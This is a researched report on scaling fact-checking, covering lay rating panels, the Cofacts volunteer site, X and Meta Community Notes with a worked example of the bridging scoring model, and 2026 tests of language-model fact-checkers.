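Allen and colleagues tested this on the 207 flagged articles that their three professional fact-checkers had rated. Facebook had supplied 796 links, favouring civic and health topics, widely shared posts and articles that its models classified as likely to be false. The researchers dropped 299 of the links, more than a third, because neither the headline nor the opening sentence (the lede) made a factual claim, which made them unsuitable for a panel that reads only headlines and ledes. They also dropped 34 dead links, then drew the 207 at random from the rest.

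In February 2020, Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans as lay raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each rater saw the headline and lede of 20 articles, and half the raters also saw the publisher's web address. On average, raters spent 36 seconds on each article. They answered seven questions about it, such as whether the event had happened and whether the article was unbiased, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. The fact-checkers answered the same questions after reading the full article and researching it online.

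About 100 people rated each article, which let the researchers simulate smaller panels. For every even size from 2 to 26, they repeatedly drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random and averaged their scores. When raters could see the publisher, the scores of 8-person panels had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score. This was not significantly below 0.62, the average correlation between one fact-checker and another. Without the publisher's name, panels needed 12 raters to get that close. With the name and 22 raters, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above the correlation between fact-checkers.

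That last comparison overstates the panel's performance. The 0.66 is the panel's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, while the 0.62 is between individual fact-checkers. An average is easier to agree with because some individual errors cancel out. If the three fact-checkers' scores varied equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would mean about 0.57 with any one of them. Twenty-two lay people, each spending 36 seconds on a headline, would then come close to matching a professional who has researched the article, but not surpass one.

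A platform that wants to label articles also needs a cut-off score. With the best cut-off, panels of 26 sorted articles into true and not true with 82.6% accuracy when all three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74.2% when they had not. Precision, the share of posts labelled false that really are false, depends on how common false posts are. A panel that judges 80% of true posts and 80% of false posts correctly would have a precision of 80% in a queue where half the posts are false, but only 4% on an open feed where 1% are. Panels are therefore suitable for posts that have already been flagged by other means.

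The researchers estimate that ten ratings cost roughly $0.90 per article, counting only the time spent rating. They actually paid each person $2.25 to rate 20 articles and fill out some questionnaires, which comes to about $1.13 for ten ratings of one article. At that price, the five-person team in the earlier example could have a panel rate all 900 of its readers' claims for about $1,000 a month.

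### Ratings of fresh news

Cameron Martel and three of the researchers from this experiment concluded in a review that fairly small lay crowds can approximate professional judgments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, were less optimistic after testing panels on newly published news. They took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality news sources, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers rated each of the 135 articles within 72 hours of publication. Everyone received the full article.

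An article counted as false if that was the fact-checkers' most common answer. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time. Lay panels that decided by their own most common answer matched the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time, whether the researchers drew them at random or balanced them politically. Panels of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The researchers also trained machine-learning models on the lay answers, and the best two reached 68%, against 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles. That gap is two articles at most, so the results are nearly tied. But most other models did no better than simple voting, and picking the best two after seeing the results probably overstates how well the method works.

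Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. Facebook's articles came from both mainstream and unreliable publishers, so raters who saw the publisher could do fairly well by trusting the reputable ones. This doesn't work if every article comes from a low-quality source. In a Tech Policy Press article comparing the two studies, Godel's team mentions preliminary work in which ordinary people were significantly better at judging mainstream news than news from low-quality sources. Many of Facebook's articles were also months or years old, so some raters may have known how the stories turned out. Godel's raters often had to judge a story before any fact-checker had written about it.

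The length of the text is a less likely explanation. In *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, which reports experiments with fresh news, people judged articles better when they could read the whole text rather than just the headline and lede. If anything, having the full text should have helped Godel's raters.

Allen's team also averaged fine-grained scores, which preserve a rater's degree of doubt, while Godel's simple rules only counted votes. Godel's team held panels to a stricter standard by comparing them with how well one professional matched the combined view of the others. Because all of these things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Godel's test is closer to the task of a platform that wants to label posts in their first three days, while Allen's result is a better guide to clearing a backlog of flagged articles.

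### Choosing the raters and the task

Careful task design can make lay ratings much more accurate. In two earlier experiments, crowd workers correctly sorted politicians' statements into true and false only 57% and 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues redesigned the task in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (2024). They recruited people through Prolific, which has a better reputation for data quality than Mechanical Turk, and gave each person 8 statements instead of 11. They also replaced a crowded screen with a sequence of steps, including a compulsory web search. Ten people rated each of 120 recent PolitiFact statements, and their average rating matched PolitiFact's verdict 81.7% of the time.

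The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of these changes, though the researchers suspect that the quality of the raters mattered most. PolitiFact had already finished checking every statement, so raters could find more evidence than they could for a new rumour.

Panels are better at broad distinctions than fine ones. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), American crowd workers used a search engine to judge statements by American and Australian politicians. They agreed little with one another on scales of 3, 6 or 100 levels, but their ratings separated true statements from false ones once the researchers merged neighbouring categories. So a platform would be unwise to publish a panel's distinction between "false" and "mostly false".

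Agreement with experts levelled off at 8 to 10 raters in La Barbera's experiment, as the formula predicts when raters share some of their errors. A platform that can collect 30 ratings should usually divide them among three posts instead of using them all on one.

**Selection and balance.** Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with Allen's fact-checkers. Yet restricting a panel of 26 to any of these groups did not significantly improve its agreement with the fact-checkers. The main benefit was that a panel about half the size could agree with the fact-checkers as well as they agreed with each other. A Democrats-only panel would also lose the protection against charges of bias that makes lay panels attractive. Equal numbers from two parties make sense in the United States, but not in a country where a large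 majority shares a false belief about a small minority, because a plain average of the ratings would label the belief accurate. Community Notes instead requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

Studies conflict on whether searching the web helps lay people judge accuracy. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), which tested liberal and conservative raters on 374 articles, reports that doing research improved raters' judgments and reduced partisan bias. But *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found in five experiments that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the experiments with recent news, encouraging people to search raised belief in both true and false stories.

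The pages raters find probably matter more than whether they search. Soon after a false story appears, a rater may find little except other sites repeating it. If all the raters find the same bad pages, their errors become more correlated, so adding raters helps less. A platform could let panels search when rating older claims, where good evidence exists, and test separately whether searching helps with new ones.

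**Recruited or self-selected raters.** Recruiting raters and assigning posts to them at random makes it harder for a group to protect a false story, because many of its members would have to be invited and then happen to be assigned that post. If users choose what to rate, the group's members can simply pick that post. However, volunteers are cheaper and may know more about the subject.

### From a score to an explanation

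A panel produces a score, which can be used to rank posts. Allen and colleagues recommended ranking posts lower in proportion to how inaccurate people think they are, which avoids a hard cut-off between true and false. A score is much less useful as a label. An average of 4 out of 7 could mean that ten people were unsure, or that five were certain the post was true and five were certain it was false. If a post contains two claims, the score does not show which one is wrong. It also gives readers no source to check.

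Early attempts to get explanations from volunteers went badly. TruthSquad, a 2010 pilot run with FactCheck.org, invited readers to rate quotes and contribute evidence under a journalist's guidance. Many people took part, but they supplied few useful links. Full Fact's *Crowdsourced Factchecking* (2018) quotes the project's leader, Fabrice Florin, as writing that staff had posted two-thirds of the reviews and most of the links. As a result, each quote took the editors up to two days. TruthSquad mainly aimed to teach news literacy, so it was not a pure test of scale, but Florin concluded that it had taken more labour than expected.

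FactcheckEU, a volunteer project covering European politics, had similar trouble with editing. Its founder, Alexios Mantzarlis, told Full Fact that his team, never larger than three, reviewed everything except the work of its more senior contributors. Drafts often went back and forth for several days, and either this took longer than it would have taken the editors to write the check themselves, or the volunteer lost interest. Volunteers also quickly claimed the interesting topics, leaving it unclear who would check the dull but important ones. They were most useful for translating finished checks.

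Cofacts, a Taiwanese site founded in 2017, has been far more successful. People submit suspicious messages, and volunteers reply with a label and an explanation, which other users can vote up or down. By July 2021 it had received more than 60,000 requests and published more than 55,000 replies. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese fact-checking organisations, MyGoPen and Taiwan FactCheck Center.

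Cofacts was fast, partly because it reused professional work. When a professional check already existed, the median reply took 17 minutes, and about half of the matched replies linked directly to one of the two organisations. Cofacts also answered first in 754 of the 879 matched requests that the professionals had not yet covered. However, the researchers measured response times from when someone asked Cofacts, and the professionals may not have seen the message by then.

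On 321 matched claims that Cofacts volunteers had answered before professional fact-checkers did, the two groups gave the same true-or-false label 98.8% of the time. But the professionals had judged 309 of these claims false, so a volunteer who always answered "false" would have agreed with them 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.85. That is still strong agreement, and higher than professionals usually reach with one another, but the comparison included only 12 true claims and excluded claims without a clear true or false label.

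Averaging explains little of this success, since 61% of the requests that Zhao and Naaman matched for the accuracy comparison had received only one reply, with no second opinion to offset a mistake. One account had written about 48% of all the replies on the site, and eight others another 33%. Cofacts shows that a few dedicated amateurs can do work close to professional quality, but a platform can't count on finding such people in every country and language, and Cofacts would lose almost half its output if its most active contributor stopped.

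## Community Notes and agreement across political lines

Like Cofacts, Community Notes depends on volunteers who choose which posts to check, but the public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule is called bridging. The platform's software uses past ratings to work out which raters usually disagree, so nobody has to recruit a balanced panel.

### From request to display

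Any X user can request a note on a post. If enough people ask, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes did well, but contributors can write about any post. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a person needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. Newcomers can only rate notes at first. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the status a note eventually receives.

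The writer fills in a form that asks whether the post is misleading and why. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the options, which include a factual error, an altered photo or video, outdated information, missing context, an unverified claim presented as fact, and a joke that readers might take literally, so a post can qualify for a note without containing a false claim. The writer then adds the text of the note, usually with a source. In the programme's first four years, 79.6% of English-language notes contained a link, most often to X itself, Wikipedia or YouTube.

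Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". Many come across it while browsing, but X also looks for raters. X's contributor guide page *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab with up to ten posts whose notes need ratings, and alerts sent to randomly selected contributors. X favours recent posts that it expects to attract many likes and reposts, and notes by authors with a good record, so a newcomer's note on an obscure post is unlikely to get this help.

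X recalculates note scores every hour. Notes that reach the status "Currently Rated Helpful" are visible to everyone under the post. Notes with low enough scores become "Currently Rated Not Helpful". All other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see them. A note's status can change for two weeks after its author submits it, and then it locks.

### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model when most of them worked at Twitter. It treats each rating as a number, now 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

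predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is an overall mean, which reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater intercept. It is high for people who rate most notes helpful and low for harsh raters.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater factor, the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints that runs from negative to positive.
- *f*ₙ is the note factor, the note's position on the same scale. If rater and note are on the same side, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.
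- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The software has no record of raters' political parties. If one group keeps liking notes that another dislikes, the fitting process gives the two groups factors with opposite signs. The scale represents whatever division best explains the ratings, which is political when politics divides raters most.

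To fit the model, the software looks for the values that minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + sum of *i*ᵤ² + sum of *i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (sum of *f*ᵤ² + sum of *f*ₙ²).

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The rest is a penalty that pulls every term towards zero unless the ratings justify a larger value. Because the penalty is five times as large for intercepts as for factors, the model attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoint, and only the rest to the note itself. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they valued precision over recall, since showing bad notes would put the community and Twitter's reputation at risk.

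The penalty affects thinly rated notes most. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, derives its size for X's current data. Let *k* be the number of ratings and *r* the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater intercept and the viewpoint product. Then

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

This has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. To appear, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

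X has added to this system over time. In the 2022 version, the software ran the model twice and dropped unreliable raters in between, including anyone whose early ratings matched notes' provisional status less than 66% of the time. This filter removed about half of all raters and ratings. It keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it also gives more influence to people who tend to agree with the outcome. Since November 2025, X has also used a second type of model, the Gaussian scorer, which can approve notes with fewer ratings. The original model and its main variants still account for 89.4% of decisions, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026).

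### Two notes with the same average

Suppose two notes each have 40 ratings, 32 of them "Helpful", so both average 0.8. For simplicity, assume that every rater has a factor of either +1 or −1 and an intercept of zero, and that the overall mean is 0.2.

Twenty people from each side rated the first note, and 16 on each side found it helpful. Both sides' ratings average 0.8, so the note's viewpoint doesn't help explain them. Before any penalty, the note's factor is therefore 0, and 0.2 + *i*ₙ = 0.8 gives an intercept of 0.6.

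The other note attracted 32 raters from the positive side, who all found it helpful, and 8 from the negative side, who all did not. The model now has to satisfy two equations:

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 for the supporters,

0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0 for the opponents.

Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.3, and subtracting them gives *f*ₙ = 0.5. The intercept *i*ₙ equals 0.5, the average rating the note would have had if both sides had rated it in equal numbers, minus the overall mean of 0.2. The note averaged 0.8 only because its supporters outnumbered its opponents four to one.

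The table adds the penalties and two variations.

| Note | Helpful, positive side | Helpful, negative side | Average | Intercept | Factor | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by both sides | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0 | Yes |
| Liked by one side | 32 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.51 | No |
| Liked by both sides, few ratings | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 | No |
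| Liked by all of one side and half of the other | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.24 | Yes |

The last row shows that a note can bridge the two sides even if one side strongly supports it and the other is split, as long as enough people from both sides rate it.

Notes like the one in the row with few ratings are very common. At this level of support, a note needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and even with unanimous support it would need nine. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes on X that passed every check in a reconstruction of the original model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them (178,783) had a high enough average but too few ratings. Of these, 68.8% of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from established raters after their first three days.

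### Helpfulness as evidence of accuracy

The intercept measures whether people on both sides found a note more helpful than their habits and viewpoints would predict. The model seems to select such notes well. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared the notes it selected with those selected by simpler methods, such as requiring 84% of ratings to be "Helpful". Republicans found the model's selections about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points.

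Cross-party support is also evidence that a note is accurate, because people with opposing views are less likely to make the same errors. Someone who approves a correction of their own side's politician probably did so despite wanting to reject it. But both sides can hold the same false belief or trust the same bad source, and no step in the process requires anyone to check the note's facts. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that notes are not guaranteed to meet a minimum standard of accuracy. An accurate note can also fail to win support from both sides because it sounds combative or because one side dislikes what it says.

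Using a single scale of viewpoints is also a weakness in countries without two clear political camps. The Oversight Board warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that political, ethnic, religious, linguistic and caste divisions may overlap in ways that one scale can't represent. Two parties drawn from the same majority could then agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the model would count this as bridging. Wojcik and colleagues found in 2022 that adding a second factor barely improved the model's predictions, but their data came only from the United States.

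Few studies have tested the accuracy of notes directly. In the best-known one, Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals assess 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 97% were accurate, while Laprevotte gives the figure as 98%. This is an impressive result on a subject where a bad note could do harm, but contributors had a large medical literature to cite, and the study doesn't establish how accurate notes are about a war or an election.

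In a broader comparison, Saeed and colleagues (2022) matched notes from the pilot period with published fact-checks and also found far more agreement than disagreement. However, the comparison covers only claims that both note writers and fact-checkers chose to check, which favours agreement, as with the matched claims of Snopes and PolitiFact. The two groups are also not fully independent. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that one note in twenty explicitly refers to a fact-checking source, and that the proportion is higher on sensitive topics.

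Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked Grok about allows a rough check on how often notes are wrong. Fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged true displayed a note calling them misleading. That false-alarm rate is low, but it is weak evidence that most notes are right, because few posts display notes at all. Grok judged about 9,800 posts true, and 2% of those is 196, so up to a fifth of the 968 posts with displayed notes could be ones that Grok considered true. Many of these notes may still be right, since Grok makes mistakes and a true post can lack important context.

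### Posts that never get a note

X displays only about one note in ten. Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1,614,743 notes from the first four years, of which 8.3% reached "Helpful" status and 87.7% stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which 91,670 (10.7%) were shown. The rate for human writers is lower, because these totals include notes by AI accounts, which are shown more often. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports a shown rate of 18.0% for AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the human rate, so the human rate was below 9%.

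Some of the notes that X doesn't display are wrong or badly written, and several may compete for the same post, so a low shown rate doesn't mean that X hides nine good notes for each one it displays. Other notes argue that a post needs no correction, often starting with "NNN" for "Note Not Needed". X never displays notes that call a post accurate, however many people rate them helpful, so readers who doubt a true post don't see them. Contributors had written 2,981 of these notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

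Counting posts avoids some of these problems. Of the posts that had a note proposed in the first four years, 13.55% ever had one displayed. Contributors favour popular posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, posts with at least one proposed note made up 15.6% of posts but had 33.6% of all likes. Posts with a displayed note had 5.3% of the likes, so the public never saw most of this work on popular posts.

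People write many notes on contested subjects, but these notes have particular trouble at the rating stage. Politics accounted for roughly 30% to 45% of notes in the main subject categories each month. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that accurate notes are less likely to become "Helpful" the more polarising the content is. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. The group decided for itself which notes were accurate, so the exact figure deserves caution, but a rule that requires agreement between opponents would produce this pattern.

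The post with the most notes in the first four years was Donald Trump's August 2023 mugshot, captioned "Election Interference, Never Surrender!". It received 90 notes, and X displayed none of them. That may have been right, because the caption is closer to an opinion than to a claim that evidence could settle. But Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that in such cases notes go undisplayed because the available ratings are split among too many of them.

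Opponents can also keep a note hidden on purpose. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current rules, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets displayed. Blocking a good note is much easier than getting a bad one displayed because the system puts precision first.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would show more notes. It displays a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those behind five notes that X displayed earlier, with similar safeguards for support on both sides. For notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X displayed. Laprevotte assessed the added notes with ratings that X collects from randomly chosen users, who have not sought out the post. The added notes were rated "Helpful" in 85.8% of these ratings, compared with 90.8% for all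 the notes X displayed, so many hidden notes are evidently almost as good as the visible ones. The rule would make suppression harder, since one account could block only 5.6% of its targets, but it would weaken protection against promotion, since five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets displayed.

### Writers and languages

Relatively few people write the notes that appear. Since 2024 the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. A small group also writes most of the notes overall, shown or not. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an estimate that the top 10% of contributors write about 58% of them. The most prolific account in the first four years, which was probably automated, wrote 33,186 notes, about 2% of the total. Nearly all of them warned about cryptocurrency scams.

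X depends far less on any single writer than Cofacts does, and its larger problem is turnover. About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, but many soon stop. Among people who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. So far X has found enough new writers to replace those who leave, helped by its expansion into new countries, which ended in 2024.

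Most authors never see their notes appear. Displaying more notes would help readers, but it may not keep authors writing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The notes should be of nearly equal quality, so a difference in later writing would reflect the effect of being shown. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in 2025 that having a first note shown made authors 5% more likely to write again. With more data, the researchers now say it is unclear whether there is any positive effect.

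Contributors have written notes in 103 languages, but only 16% of note writers have used more than one. Correcting a claim that spreads in a smaller language therefore depends on a small group of contributors, which must include a writer and enough raters with different viewpoints. Several submissions to the Oversight Board presented evidence from X that contributors are far less likely to rate notes in languages other than English, and X is far less likely to publish them.

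### Meta's results in the United States

Meta's version follows the same principle, but raters can choose only "Helpful" or "Not helpful", can't change their minds, and must submit 10 ratings before any of them count. If software finds identical or nearly identical posts, Meta asks contributors whether the note fits those too, which should reduce false matches. The author of a post can also ask for different contributors to review a note, which stays up in the meantime.

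For judging results, the largest difference between X and Meta is how much data they publish. X publishes its code, notes and ratings. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release comparable data, but by November 2026 it offered only a dashboard of notes from the previous 24 hours. The Board received some performance figures in confidence and said it could not assess how well the American programme worked.

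In September 2026 Meta announced that the daily volume of Community Notes in the United States was double that of the independent fact-checks they had replaced. A day later, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an analysis for Indicator, reported that among posts debunked by the American bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025, 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X had a note. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines, nicotine pouches and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Mantzarlis was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network and is not a neutral party. His figures don't contradict Meta's, because Meta counted notes and he measured the share of debunked posts that had one.

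Meta counted labels, while Mantzarlis measured the share of a particular set of posts that received them. Suppose fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day and contributors now label 200, only 3 of which the fact-checkers would have chosen. The number of labels has doubled, but 97 of the 100 posts that fact-checkers would have labeled have none. Contributors may have corrected many other false posts that AFP never examined, so 3.0% is not the share of all false posts on Instagram that they labeled, but it does show that notes are a poor substitute for the checks AFP was making.

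The reason for the small overlap is unknown. Contributors may have ignored these posts, or they may have written notes that did not win support from both sides. X's public data can show which happened, but Meta publishes only the notes that succeeded. Meta's spokesperson said its programme is newer than X's and needs time. Even on X, though, about four in five of the posts that AFP debunked had no note.

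Meta's comparison of the volume of notes and fact-checks is hard to interpret. The company says it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. If it compared these with half as many fact-checks, it probably left out the many copies of each checked post that its software also labelled. Meta's spokesperson instead described the comparison as twice as many labelled posts a day, which could include copies in both totals. Without the underlying counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether American users now see more or fewer labels than before.

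*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines the content of notes from around the November 2026 midterm elections. Mantzarlis used the dashboard's data feed to collect 6,519 notes published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. He used a language model to identify those about American politics, and agreed with it on 90% of the notes he reviewed by hand. The model classified 1,669 notes as political, about a quarter of the total, with a higher share on Threads and Facebook than on Instagram.

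Many of the notes added unnecessary context or gave an opinion instead of checking a fact. People on both sides can find such notes helpful even if the post contains no error, so twice as many notes does not mean twice as many corrections. But some of the notes debunked claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag.

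## Letting a language model give the verdict

A false post gets no visible note if no contributor writes one or if raters on both sides don't agree on it. A language model that gives the verdict itself needs neither writers nor raters, so it can answer questions about far more posts. But no human checks the answer before readers see it, so the model's accuracy matters much more, as does its ability to abstain when there is too little evidence.

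### From a post to a verdict

Take the earlier post that claims Congress voted itself a 21% pay rise, adds that petrol has never cost more, and calls Congress a disgrace. An automated system would usually handle it in six steps:

1. The model splits the post into claims. It keeps the pay rise and the petrol price, drops the opinion, and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example "Members of the US Congress voted in 2022 to raise their own salaries by 21%."
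2. It writes search queries for each claim. "Congress 21% pay rise" may mostly find pages that repeat the rumour, so a good system also tries neutral queries such as "congressional salaries by year".
3. A search engine returns a list of pages. The system ranks them by relevance, opens the best few and extracts the passages that bear on the claim.
4. The model compares these passages with the claim. A table of congressional salaries with no change since 2009 contradicts it. An article about larger office budgets in the 2022 spending bill may explain where the rumour came from.
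5. The model chooses a verdict, searches again or abstains. The usual options are "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" (credible sources point both ways) and "not enough information", which doesn't imply that the claim is false.
6. It writes an explanation, ideally with links to the pages it used.

In older systems, a fixed program runs these steps in order. In newer ones, called agents, the model decides after each result whether to search, open a page or stop. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. It was allowed up to 30 searches and page visits per claim and used nine on average. If a search finds a professional's finished check, the model can repeat that verdict, which amounts to claim matching. An AI note writer can follow the same steps, but human raters decide whether the public sees the note.

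The explanation can be wrong even if the verdict is right. Models sometimes hallucinate, adding statements their source doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports October 2026 figures from the company Vectara, which measures how often this happens when a model summarises a document it is given. Rates for the latest models of four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, and some older models had lower rates. So even when an explanation links to a real page, the page may not contain what the explanation attributes to it.

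Earlier programs did not use evidence. They classified texts as true or false by writing style, word frequencies and sentiment, and later by how posts spread through a network (Xu, Jin and colleagues, *LiveFact*, 2026). A classifier that judges wording can learn that outrage is common in false posts, but it cannot tell which of "Congress raised its salaries in 2022" and "Congress raised its office budgets in 2022" is true. A classifier that judges the source will accept a reputable newspaper's mistakes.

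### Accuracy in 2026 tests

Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on six collections of claims with known verdicts, first from memory and then with OpenAI's web search. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the small trained model in the last column.

| Collection | Subject | GPT-5.4 from memory | GPT-5.4 with search | OpenFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Claims from 50 fact-checking organisations | 53.4 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
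| QuanTemp++ | Numbers and dates | 44.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 |
| ClaimPlus | Recent claims on many subjects | 51.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| SciFact | Scientific findings | 79.3 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Climate-FEVER | Climate | 48.6 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| HealthFC | Health | 61.5 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| **Average** | | **56.3** | **65.0** | **70.4** |

Search helped a great deal with the kinds of claims that fact-checking organisations handle, but not with scientific, climate or health claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would probably beat GPT-5.4's score from memory on AVeriTeC, since 57% of the claims in its training set are refuted.

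Because some verdicts are so much more common than others, researchers also report macro F1. For each label, the F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are false and a program calls all of them false. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 score is 0.95 for "false" and 0 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.47. On AVeriTeC, GPT-5.4 with search had an accuracy of 77.0% but a macro F1 of 0.49, so it must have done badly on at least some of the rarer labels.

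GPT-5.4 may also have found existing fact-checks of the same claims. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites and any pages published after the claim for agents that used their own search tool, but they do not describe such a block on OpenAI's search. OpenFC's 75.4% on AVeriTeC is therefore better evidence of independent checking. However, OpenFC had trained on other claims from AVeriTeC, QuanTemp++ and SciFact. On the three collections that were new to it, it averaged 56.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with search (56.1%).

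Newer models don't all make good checkers either. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with their reasoning off or at a low setting. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. Guessing would score 0.5. On claims with some details redacted, the results ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68% to 70% of the true claims false. More reasoning or a search tool might well have raised the scores, but a platform that has to answer millions of questions will be tempted to use small models or fast settings like these.

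Finding the evidence is the hardest part for many systems. In the published results that Chen, He and Li (2026) compare in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, accuracy is 54.2% to 72.8% when systems retrieve their own evidence, and above 81.6% when they receive evidence that human annotators selected. Chen and colleagues then gave models instructions based on the published guidelines of the news agency AFP. This raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, to 76.9% for the best model. Most of the gain came from better searching.

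Hindsight explains part of the gap between retrieved and selected evidence. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recovered reliable publication dates for 2,232 pieces of AVeriTeC's evidence and found that 18.8% were published after the claim. With only the earlier evidence, their model classified claims as true or false with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 84.4% when it could also use later evidence. They attribute about half of this difference to hindsight itself, since removing undated pages also left the model with less evidence.

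Language models can fail to reject false claims even when they are given good evidence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false claims that each misrepresent a real scientific paper, and gave them either the whole paper or the relevant passages. GPT-5 rejected at most 74.6% of the claims and Claude Opus 4.7 at most 44.6%. With the whole paper and a short prompt, GPT-5 rejected only 32.5%, and detailed fact-checking instructions more than doubled that.

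### Finished fact-checks as evidence

The best-known study of political claims reported much higher scores, but for a different task. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old. Each model had to assign one of PolitiFact's six ratings to 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024, or answer "Not Enough Information".

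When answering from memory, the standard models scored a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Guessing at random among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. The six-step scale partly explains the low scores, since even professionals often disagree about neighbouring ratings. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Where they improved on the standard models, the gain averaged 0.06, and one of Google's reasoning models scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart.

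Web search raised macro F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. Nearly half of the answers from the two OpenAI models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. In those cases the models had found PolitiFact's verdict, which is useful to someone asking about an old rumour but doesn't show that the models could have checked the claim themselves.

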